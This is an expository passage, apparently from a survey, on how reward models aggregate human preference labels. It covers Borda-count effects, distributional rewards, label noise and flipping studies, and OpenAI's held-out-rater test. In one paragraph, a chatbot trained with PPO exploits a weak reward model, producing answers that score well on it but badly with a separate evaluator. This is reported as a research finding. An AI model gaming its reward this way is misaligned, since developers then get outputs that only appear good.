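An average over labels is easy to interpret with two layouts, but the outcome is less obvious with three or more answers to the same prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled choices ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter, given three candidates, gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third.

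Let three raters rank the answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and let two others rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Points from the three | Points from the two | Borda score | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Y | 3 | 4 | 7 | 70% |
| Z | 0 | 2 | 2 | 20% |

X beats both Y and Z by three votes to two, but Y has the highest Borda score because all five raters put it above Z. If the raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for Y, 0 for X and −1.24 for Z. The model therefore predicts that Y will beat X 58% of the time, although 60% of the raters prefer X to Y.

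The reason is that each answer gets only one number. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Where the loss is lowest, its slope with respect to each score is zero, and this happens when the predicted and actual win rates of every answer $y$ match on average over its opponents $z$:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

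The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The model matches each answer's overall win rate but may mispredict how often it beats a particular alternative.

The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all the answers. In the example, the second assumption affects whether the model scores X or Y higher. Suppose the developer draws both answers in a pair at random but includes Z less often. Once Z makes up less than a fifth of the draws, the model scores X above Y, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed and everyone ranks Z below Y.

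Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO also follows Borda count, and that even a rarely sampled answer can change the ranking. In their example, two equally common types of people have opposite favorites, and raising a third answer's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of those favorites. They found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. After estimating how much each political group liked each response, they calculated that Borda count would put "not too likely" first, although it was every group's second or third choice. A moderate change in how often each response appeared as an alternative produced a different winner.

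It is debatable whether Borda count is a bad rule. It favors answers that most people find acceptable, and in the example Y is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. To illustrate it, Shirali and colleagues describe one type of reader who strongly wants long summaries, another who strongly wants short ones, and a third who slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count but the lowest average satisfaction.

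Borda count also gives little weight to how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The information mildly annoys the majority and may decide whether a poorer student can afford college, but each comparison counts once and doesn't record how strongly the person prefers an answer. They also proved that no method can reliably recover average satisfaction from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

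Some kinds of variation don't distort the pooled ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking agrees with average satisfaction if deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Occasion noise and random label flips may come close to meeting these conditions. Quirks generally don't, because they are reactions to particular features, such as caveats or bullets, and so make opinions vary more on some answers than on others.

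A simulation in the same paper shows how large the effect can be. Each option is a number between 0 and 1 equal to its average value across the population. Everyone agrees on the value of options below 0.8. For the rest, half the population gets twice that average and half gets nothing. The learned scores closely follow Borda count, which ranks a divisive option with an average value of 0.9 the same as an undisputed option worth 0.4.

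Developers can change the voting rule without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues point out that if several people label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, training follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. X would then come first. Keeping only the majority's choice also removes a prolific rater's advantage on any pair where others outvote that person, but it requires several labels per pair, which most datasets lack.

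Raters can also manipulate Borda count. If the three supporters of X falsely rank Y last, the scores become 6 for X, 5 for Z and 4 for Y, so X wins. In the data, that strategy would look like a quirk, a consistent and unusual dislike of answers like Y.

All of this describes an idealized model that can give each answer any score. In a real reward model, the same parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a model with this restriction can rank answer A above answer B even when every rater prefers B. The proof uses a simple linear model and a specially constructed case, so it shows that such failures are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are.

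### How reward models scored divided pairs in 2024

In theory, a reward model trained on every label should give similar scores to two answers when raters disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where they had traced disagreement mainly to matters of taste such as length. In 20% of the MultiPref disagreements they examined, both answers were refusals that differed only in manner. Creative taste played a part in 14% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 22% of those in HelpSteer2.

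For each of the two datasets, the researchers trained one reward model on the majority label for each pair and another on every individual label. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and tested each reward model on 500 held-out pairs from its dataset. They measured how often a pair with strong disagreement got a smaller score gap than a pair without it (the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing). Training on majority labels gave 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Training on all labels gave 0.438 and 0.489, so the extra labels did not help the models tell divided pairs from agreed ones.

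Size didn't help either. On MultiPref, a public reward model from Skywork with 27 billion parameters reached 0.494, and one from Nvidia with 70 billion reached 0.400. Skywork's model gave its preferred answer an average probability of 84% on pairs where the raters agreed on a winner, and still 76% on pairs where most of them had called a tie.

Training on all labels made the models less confident everywhere, even on pairs where raters agreed. On those pairs in MultiPref, the average probability for the favored answer fell from 79% to 67%. To do better, a model would have to predict from the text of a new pair whether people will split over it. Even then, it could only output a small gap between the two answers' scores, which is also what it outputs when the answers are equally good.

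One HelpSteer2 model, which predicted 1-to-5 ratings from aggregated labels, had an average gap in predicted ratings of 1.57 on agreed pairs and 1.22 on divided ones. "As decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones" is therefore a slight exaggeration for that model. A confident prediction on a divided pair can also be right. If three of four raters choose A, the pair can count as divided, yet a prediction of 75% for A is exactly right.

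Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) avoid that problem in *Beyond the Binary* by comparing predictions with estimated shares of the population. They asked three people to estimate, for 150 pairs, how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. A popular open reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates on prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 on prompts with several. The average error was 16 percentage points on the first group and 26 on the second. The estimates are guesses rather than votes, and only 44 prompts had a single correct answer, but the difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

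As a remedy, they had Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times and required a wider score gap when all ten verdicts agreed. The correlation on prompts with several good answers rose to 0.63. That is a small gain for 106 test items, and ten samples from one language model may not vary the way ten people do.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A more direct approach is to let the reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two forms. One predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels. The other predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and sets the chance that a rater prefers A at

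$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread stands for differences in hidden context, so it would remain even with unlimited data.

The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The labels don't record which instruction applied. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores the visible text explains. In the mean-and-spread model, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The missing instruction evidently had a detectable effect on the model, though conflicting instructions probably divide labels more sharply than raters' differences in taste do.

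Using the spread also made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving such answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The version with fixed score levels initially did so 32% of the time. The rate fell to 13% when the researchers scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalizes answers that might divide raters. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, two points below the standard model's.

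Zhang and colleagues found that the original mean-and-spread method transferred poorly to real disagreement between raters. It predicted labels on MultiPref with only 53% accuracy, against about 66% for ordinary models. Their own version learns from all the labels, including ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. It matched the ordinary models' accuracy and raised the AUROC for finding divided pairs to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A version that predicts the distribution of HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.648. At these scores, the models detect some of the disagreement but miss a lot of it.

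### Why choices alone do not fix the spread

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic problem. In the formula above, doubling both means and both standard deviations doesn't change the predicted win rate. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict that A wins 76% of the time, and so do means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2. A large difference in quality that people see very differently can therefore produce the same data as a small difference that they see alike. Because the two answers in a pair always share a prompt, this scaling factor could differ from one prompt to the next, so the estimated standard deviations may not be comparable across prompts.

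Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels to single answers, saying whether the answer's quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of passing, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the corresponding points on the normal curve, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1 .$$

With thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If it passes the lower one 69% of the time and the higher one still 50%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. In simulations with known true values, the method recovered both the mean and the spread.

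The experiments on real data used MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two similar datasets, with reward models trained on the share of votes for each answer. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose at every model size. The table shows the results for MultiPref.

| Size of Llama model | Bradley–Terry | Mean and spread, no thresholds | Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Thresholds from Skywork |
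|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 44.7% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 67.0% |
| 3 billion | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 83.1% | 82.9% |

The gains were much smaller on a second benchmark, PPE-P. There the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 60.4% to at most 61.3%, and the 3-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's thresholds fell from 59.3% to 58.2%.

These improvements may have little to do with the spread. The threshold labels came from AI systems, either a Skywork reward model or DeepSeek's language models acting as judges. On RewardBench, the Skywork model scores 93.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 81.7%, so the new reward models may have learned what good answers look like from better graders. The ordinary models in the comparison were trained without those grades, and the right control would have been a Bradley–Terry model trained with them. The mean-and-spread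 model without thresholds did about as well as the Bradley–Terry model overall, which suggests that a spread alone adds little.

It is also unclear whose disagreement the fitted spread represents. A single AI grader gives each answer one grade, which doesn't show how people differ over it. Fang and colleagues also dropped every pair with tied votes, which are the pairs raters disagree on most. In one of the four datasets, PersonalLLM, the ten raters were themselves reward models.

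The version with thresholds did stay stable when the researchers trained a small chatbot against it with PPO. When they used the version without thresholds, or a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels, the chatbot soon produced answers that scored well with the model it was trained against but badly with a separate, larger reward model used for evaluation. Choosing answers by a low point of the predicted distribution also gave better results than choosing by a high one, consistent with the earlier finding on harmful answers. No people judged the outputs in these tests.

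### Matching the vote without recovering the voters

A group of reward models can represent disagreement among raters even if each model gives an answer a single score rather than a distribution of scores. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained groups of eight so that the share of models favoring an answer would match the share of raters who did. The groups matched the raters' votes more closely than any single model that always picks one winner could. That comparison favors the groups, because a single Bradley–Terry model can also represent a three-to-one split by outputting a probability of 75%. Unlike a single ranking, though, a group can represent opposing choices.

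Even a reward model that perfectly matched the votes on every pair would not recover the individual raters' preferences. Suppose half the votes favor bullets over prose and half favor short answers over long ones. Four of the eight models might like short bulleted answers and the other four long prose, or four might like long bulleted answers and the other four short prose. Both groups would produce the same votes. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the types of rater and how common each is, if the dataset records which labels came from the same rater.

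## What models do with wrong labels

Pooled labels determine which scores fit best on average, but a large network can also fit individual labels, including misclicks that reflect nobody's preference. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers, where every picture has a correct label and they can replace a known share of the labels with wrong ones.

### Fitting noise, and fitting it late

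In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cat and truck. A standard network reached 100% accuracy on these training labels and 9.8% on test pictures, no better than guessing. With the correct labels and the same settings, it reached 100% on the training pictures and 86% on the test pictures. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories. High training accuracy is therefore no evidence that a network has found a pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats as a puzzle why networks that can fit pure noise do so well on real data.

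When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, the networks again fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share that were random. The networks had learned the remaining pattern and memorized the labels that didn't fit it.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks learn real patterns before they memorize random labels. When they randomized between 20% and 80% of the training labels, accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the random ones. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains this order by how the updates combine. Correctly labeled pictures of cats push the network in similar directions, so their effects add up, while the pushes from random labels largely cancel. Arpit and colleagues also found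 that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed the memorization of random labels without making the network worse on real ones.

Networks don't always fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks that learned arithmetic from data with some wrong answers fitted the wrong answers first. These networks used the whole dataset for every update, which can let a wrong label influence the update more than a correct one. A small network for recognizing handwritten digits showed a similar order. Reward models usually train on small batches, so the older finding that networks fit correct labels first is probably the better guide to them.

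Reward models also make fewer passes over their training data than these classifiers. The networks trained by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues began to fit random labels only after several passes, whereas a reward model typically sees each pair about once. That should protect it from learning isolated mistakes, but it gives little protection against a rater's quirk. A rater who marks down caveats in 500 pairs supplies 500 labels with the same bias, and the network can learn that pattern early.

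### Human errors have patterns too

People's mistakes are less random than the ones in these experiments. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers relabel each picture in the CIFAR-10 training set. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. Taking the majority label, with a random pick when all three differed, cut the error rate to 9.0%.

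The majority label would have been wrong less often if workers had made their mistakes independently. If every picture had also been equally hard and wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other nine classes, the majority label would have been wrong only 6% of the time. Under the same assumptions, 44% of the pictures would have had at least one wrong label, but only 40% did. So the mistakes were concentrated on certain pictures, and workers tended to make the same mistakes. They mostly confused things that look alike, such as trucks and automobiles.

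In a second set, with 100 classes and one worker per picture, 40.2% of the labels were wrong. Workers mixed up snakes and worms in about a fifth of the pictures of those animals. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was a wrong one. More labels from similar workers would only have made those mistakes look more certain.

Wei and colleagues then compared training methods on these human labels and on labels with synthetic errors that depended only on a picture's class. They found that performance differed consistently between the two, and that networks memorized the two kinds of error differently. They conclude that human errors pose problems that synthetic ones don't. One likely reason is that a network can learn a human confusion as a rule, for instance that blurry trucks are automobiles, and apply it to new pictures.

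### The arithmetic of random flips

A preference pair has no answer key, so it is less clear what a wrong label is. The simplest case is a flip, where the dataset records the opposite of what the rater would have chosen, perhaps because of a misclick. If raters prefer answer A with probability $p$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flips at random, the dataset will show A as the winner with probability

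$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p .$$

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how many labels in a set of comparisons are reversed. With $p = 0.9$ and a quarter of the labels flipped, $q$ is 0.7. A still scores higher, but the best-fitting score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85. The two answers keep their order as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. If exactly half are flipped, $q$ is 0.5 regardless of the raters' preferences.

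When a quarter of the labels are flipped, even a unanimous preference produces a gap of only 1.10, so large differences in quality shrink more than small ones. A developer also needs about four times as many labels to be equally confident about which answer raters prefer. Collecting those extra labels solves this second problem, because random flips average out.

### Why a quirk does not average out

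A quirk is a reaction to a particular feature, so the labels it reverses are concentrated on certain pairs. Suppose 5% of all labels in a dataset are reversed, and in every pair the pool of raters prefers one answer with probability 0.9. The damage depends on which pairs have the reversed labels.

| Pairs affected | Share reversed among them | Recorded preference there | Score gap there |
|---|---|---|---|
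| All | 5% | 86% | 1.82 |
| One in five | 25% | 70% | 0.85 |
| One in ten | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One in twenty | 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

In the last row, the model learns the opposite of the pool's preference on one kind of pair and the correct preference everywhere else. This could happen if one rater labeled all the pairs that differ mainly in a caveat and reversed the usual choice each time. 95% of all labels would still be right.

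More labels from that rater wouldn't help. Suppose $R$ raters each give $m$ labels on pairs of one kind, raters' quirks have variance $\tau^2$, and the noise in a single label has variance $\omega^2$. If all of these vary independently, the variance of the average label is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{\omega^2}{Rm}.$$

Raising $m$ shrinks only the second term. If both variances are 1, a hundred labels from one rater leave a variance of 1.01, while one label from each of a hundred raters leaves 0.02. Neither approach removes pool bias.

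Occasion noise can also shift many raters' labels in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit to detect whether working conditions systematically change raters' judgments. If raters at the end of a long shift all favor the shorter answer, averaging their labels will not remove the bias, even though no rater has a lasting preference for short answers.

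There is good evidence that reward models learn biases tied to features of a response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models for biases related to length, lists and similar structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of the evaluations. The paper connects these biases to patterns in the training labels, but not to particular raters.

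### Overfitting within one pass

A reward model can overfit in a single pass through the data if the same answers appear in many pairs. Ouyang and colleagues at first shuffled all the pairs from InstructGPT's rankings into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in one pass. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled pairs could update the model on the same answer eight separate times.

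The fix was to process all the pairs from one ranking together, in a single update. This stopped the overfitting, and the model predicted held-out comparisons much better. It also saved computation, because the model processed each answer only once per update. Because the loss is an average over each ranking's pairs, a ranking of nine answers no longer counted six times as much as a ranking of four.

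The 36 pairs from such a ranking still come from one person on one occasion. If a rater moves the best of nine answers to last place because it contains a caveat, eight pairs reverse at once. Processing them together prevents repeated updates on the same text but leaves all eight labels reversed. (OpenAI checked separately whether the model worked for raters who had supplied no training labels.)

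The AI company Cohere had a similar problem. *Command A* (2025) describes reward models as prone to heavy memorization, with a "catastrophic collapse" in performance on a second pass over the same data. Cohere therefore trained its reward model once on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, which a group of other reward models had relabeled, and then on about 350,000 better ones.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, link overfitting to extreme scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss encourages. They added a penalty that keeps the sum of the scores in each batch close to zero, and accuracy on difficult comparisons rose by more than 5%. They tested their models on new prompts, on answers from new chatbots, and on both together. They could not test on new raters because another reward model had supplied the labels in these tests.

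### Dropping raters and pairs

Attempts to filter out worse labels generally made the reward model less accurate in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study that used comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others didn't help, and even labels that raters gave with low confidence were better to keep than to drop.

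The flip arithmetic may explain why. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the best raters on the easiest. A label's value grows roughly with the square of its lead over chance, so a label that is right 65% of the time is still worth a little under a fifth of one that is right 85% of the time. OpenAI had also dismissed its lowest-performing raters before the test, so the worst labels may already have been gone.

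Combining raters worked better than removing them. Where several people had judged the same comparison, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent errors would produce about the same increase. If each comparison has a right answer, and raters and researchers each find it at a fixed rate, the reported agreement rates predict a rise to between 77% and 79%. This result doesn't show that the errors were occasion noise, because quirks that differ from rater to rater also cancel when three people vote.

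Filtering by pair has worked better than filtering by rater. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted the pairs in HH-RLHF by how they behaved during training. A reward model trained only on the "robust" pairs led to a better chatbot than a reward model trained on all the pairs.

### Flipping and softening suspect labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. Averaged across the ten models, the answer the rater had rejected scored higher than the chosen one on about 25% of the training pairs. The reward models had not memorized the labels on these pairs despite training on them, unlike the image classifiers, which fitted every random label.

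To check whether the suspect labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 judge a separate validation set. It agreed with 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the highest average gap, 54.4% where the gap was close to zero, and 16.4% among the 500 with the lowest. In one pair with almost no gap, the user had asked for a running routine. One reply asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program the user was looking for. Most likely, no one would have a firm preference between the two.

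They next sorted the data by gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. When they flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths, those pairs became useful training data.

This doesn't prove that the labels were mistakes. The researchers selected the pairs because their labels contradicted the models' consensus, so a model trained only on those pairs will learn something close to the opposite of that consensus. The same would happen if the raters had meant their choices and had minority tastes. In that case, flipping a label would replace the rater's real preference with the majority's.

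Softening a label is more cautious. Instead of telling the model that A won, label smoothing sets a target of $1-\alpha$ for A and $\alpha$ for B, with the loss

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(g) - \alpha\log\sigma(-g),$$

where $g$ is the score gap in A's favor. The loss is lowest at $g = \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ this is 2.20, so the model no longer gains by widening the gap forever. Cohere used a target of 0.999 for its most reliable labels, which corresponds to a gap of 6.9, and 0.5 for its most reliable ties. Smoothing limits how strongly a model can memorize one pair, but a quirk still pushes the scores in the same direction, only less far.

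Wang and colleagues found that soft labels helped most on pairs whose labels they had no reason to doubt. When they trained with ordinary labels on the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps, the training loss soon fell to nearly zero while the loss on other data rose. They attribute this to the model learning superficial patterns. Soft labels slowed this process and improved the results.

When Wang and colleagues trained on the full dataset, the ordinary reward model predicted the original validation labels better than the models with corrected or softened labels. Its accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps and then declined. On validation labels from GPT-4, its accuracy fluctuated, while the other models were stable and did better overall. Wang and colleagues say that the ordinary model was overfitting to noise. But purely random mistakes in the training labels can't help a model predict random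 mistakes in other labels, so the ordinary model had probably learned something that recurs in the original labels. This could be, for example, the rater pool's bias, the habits of individual raters, or HH-RLHF's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The corrections also affected the chatbot. The researchers ran PPO without its usual penalty for drifting from the starting version, to isolate the reward model's effect. With the ordinary reward model, the chatbot's drift accelerated and became erratic late in training, but with corrected or softened labels it grew steadily. GPT-4 also judged the chatbots from corrected or softened labels clearly better on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and slightly better on ordinary requests for help.

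*RLTHF* (2025) reports a similar gain with DPO after flipping the labels that a model disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in OpenAI's summary data. Chatbots trained with the flipped labels beat a version without preference training 55.7% and 60.2% of the time, respectively, more often than chatbots trained on the original labels did.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong depend heavily on the method. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool for finding probable label errors. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, compared with the 25% that Wang and colleagues found suspect. It also flagged 48% of SHP, another set of human preferences, but less than 7% of three other datasets. A rate of 48% is close to what we would expect if labels were almost impossible to predict from the text, which could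 reflect differences in taste as easily as mistakes. Pan and colleagues propose a training method that leaves out a share of the labels that conflict with those on similar text. This could also exclude rare but sincere preferences.

### Flipping labels on purpose

With real data, nobody knows which labels are wrong. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 therefore flip labels deliberately and measure the effect.

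The most detailed study is by Wu (2026), who in *Aligning to Illusions* randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of HH-RLHF labels and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% flipped, its accuracy was still above 61%. The average gap between the two responses' scores was much more sensitive, falling by half when 16% of the labels were flipped for the small model and 33% for the large one.

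Accuracy holds up because it depends only on which answer scores higher, and random flips tend to preserve that order. Mathematically, the best-fitting score gap must halve by the time 25% of labels are flipped, and the small model's result fits this. The large model's figure exceeds that limit, so its scores can't simply have followed the best-fitting probabilities. It may have been overconfident, but the estimate is rough because each setting had three training runs.

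The reward models' scores also became more correlated with length, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped, though the two figures may use different measures of correlation. With half the labels flipped, they contain no information about anyone's preferences, yet the model still scored some lengths higher than others. A reward model can therefore have a bias that it didn't learn from a rater.

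Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with the undamaged model rather than with human judges. With 50% of labels flipped, the chosen answers scored no better than randomly picked ones. The damaged model's own scores still rose as it got more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen an improvement.

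In another test, Wu flipped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the close pairs almost destroyed the models' ability to separate good answers from bad, while flipping the clear ones did much less harm. Wu explains this by suggesting that reward models learn mostly from close pairs. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that models trained on close pairs perform at chance, since reversing uninformative labels should do little harm. Wu's result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

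Flipped labels are easier to find when the flip is clear. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a version of DPO that can reverse labels corrected between 27% and 85% of the flips, with higher rates for clearer flips. It gave zero weight to at most 0.05% of the unflipped comparisons. It outperformed ordinary DPO by more when flips were random than when they depended on features of the answers. Flips also depended on the pair in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), and accuracy fell sharply for every method tested as the share of flips rose. DPO was among the most sensitive methods.

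*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of flipping them, which does less damage because some replacements are right by chance. With half of the HelpSteer2 labels replaced, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 75.7% on RewardBench, down from 84.3% with no noise. With all of them replaced, it scored 53.2%, close to guessing. These models trained on the data five times, so repeated passes don't always cause the collapse that Cohere saw.

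| Experiment | Training data | Labels changed | Tied to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | HH-RLHF | At random, or the closest or clearest 30% | No |
| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* | Simulations, UltraFeedback | At random, or by features of the answers | No |
| *When Human Preferences Flip* | Two preference datasets | By features of the pair | No |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | HelpSteer2 | Random replacement | No |

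Large numbers of wrong labels can go unnoticed. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI-generated labels. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by reading the data months after the dataset's release. Raters may not catch errors either. Wu had 50 people compare answers and explain their choices, but sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 cases, though the experiment doesn't show how often labels are reversed.

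None of the four experiments in the table ties flips to particular raters. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) comes closer by allowing a rater's multiplier on the score gap to be negative, which describes someone who consistently chooses the worse option. But it covers rewards for an agent's sequences of actions, not for a chatbot's answers. Such a rater also reverses every choice, while a rater with a quirk reverses only the choices that involve a certain feature.

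A direct test for quirks could take two copies of a dataset with rater identifiers and flip the same number of labels in each, at random in the first and only on one rater's pairs with caveats in the second. If the arithmetic holds, the first reward model will have slightly smaller reward gaps on all new prompts, and the second will penalize caveats specifically. Training more models without some of the flipped pairs would then measure those pairs' counterfactual memorization, to show how much of the effect is confined to the pairs themselves.

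## OpenAI's test on raters who gave no training labels

A developer who has kept rater identifiers can look for raters' habits in a reward model without flipping any labels. The developer compares how well the model predicts the choices of its training raters with how well it predicts the choices of raters who gave no training labels, since accuracy that comes from learning raters' habits won't carry over to new people. OpenAI ran a test of this kind for InstructGPT in 2022, and the reward model was only slightly less accurate for the new raters.

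### Five groups of raters

Ouyang and colleagues divided their roughly 40 contractors into five groups. They trained a reward model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had left out each group once. The models correctly predicted 69.6 ± 0.9% of choices by left-out raters and 72.4 ± 0.4% of choices by raters in the training set, a gap of 2.8 percentage points.

The ± figures are presumably 95% confidence intervals, which Ouyang and colleagues use for error bars throughout the paper. If the two errors are independent, the gap is probably between 1.8 and 3.8 points. Rotating the groups makes the comparison fairer. Each rater's labels are left out of training for one model and used to train the other four, so a rater whose choices are hard to predict lowers both averages.

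Ouyang and colleagues describe the 72.4% as accuracy on "the preferences of labelers in their training set", which could mean the training pairs themselves or new pairs from the same people. OpenAI had a validation set of about 17,900 prompts, so it could have used new pairs. If it used the training pairs, memorizing those pairs explains some of the 2.8-point gap, so what the models learned about raters from their other labels explains less than 2.8 points. If it used new pairs, pair memorization explains none of the gap. Either way, 2.8 points is a rough upper limit on how much accuracy the models gained by learning their training raters' habits.

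### What a small gap leaves open

If the model had identified its raters and used strong individual habits to predict their choices on most pairs, the gap would have been much larger. But an average over all pairs can hide a strong effect on a few of them. For example, if raters' habits decide the choice on 7% of pairs, and the model gets 90% of those right for raters who gave training labels and 50% for those who didn't, the overall gap would be 2.8 points.

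The test would also barely detect quirks that leak into the common score. Four of the five groups each contain about 32 people. If they label equal shares of each kind of pair, a rater with a quirk of −1.4 in log-odds moves the common score by only about −0.04, which hardly helps the model predict that rater. If one prolific rater moves the score much further, predictions get worse both for raters who gave no training labels and for the other training raters, so the gap stays small. The raters could therefore differ a great deal from one another without producing a large gap.

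OpenAI's hiring had probably already reduced the differences between raters. Candidates ranked sample answers, and the researchers measured how often these rankings matched their own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. People with unusual tastes were less likely to pass. Those who passed worked from the same written instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

All of this makes the raters more alike, which reduces quirks but can add to pool bias. Leaving out a group of raters can't reveal a preference that every group shares. InstructGPT's hedging is a likely example. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. The left-out raters had the same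 instructions, so a reward model that overvalued hedging would have predicted their choices well too.

The instructions also changed during the project. Raters put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A reward model trained on the earlier labels would learn the earlier priority from all five groups.

### New raters judge the finished chatbot

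For a separate test, OpenAI hired contractors who had produced no training data. They came from the same two vendors as the original raters, Upwork and Scale AI, but did not take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original raters did. Ouyang and colleagues conclude from this that InstructGPT had not simply overfitted to its training raters' preferences.

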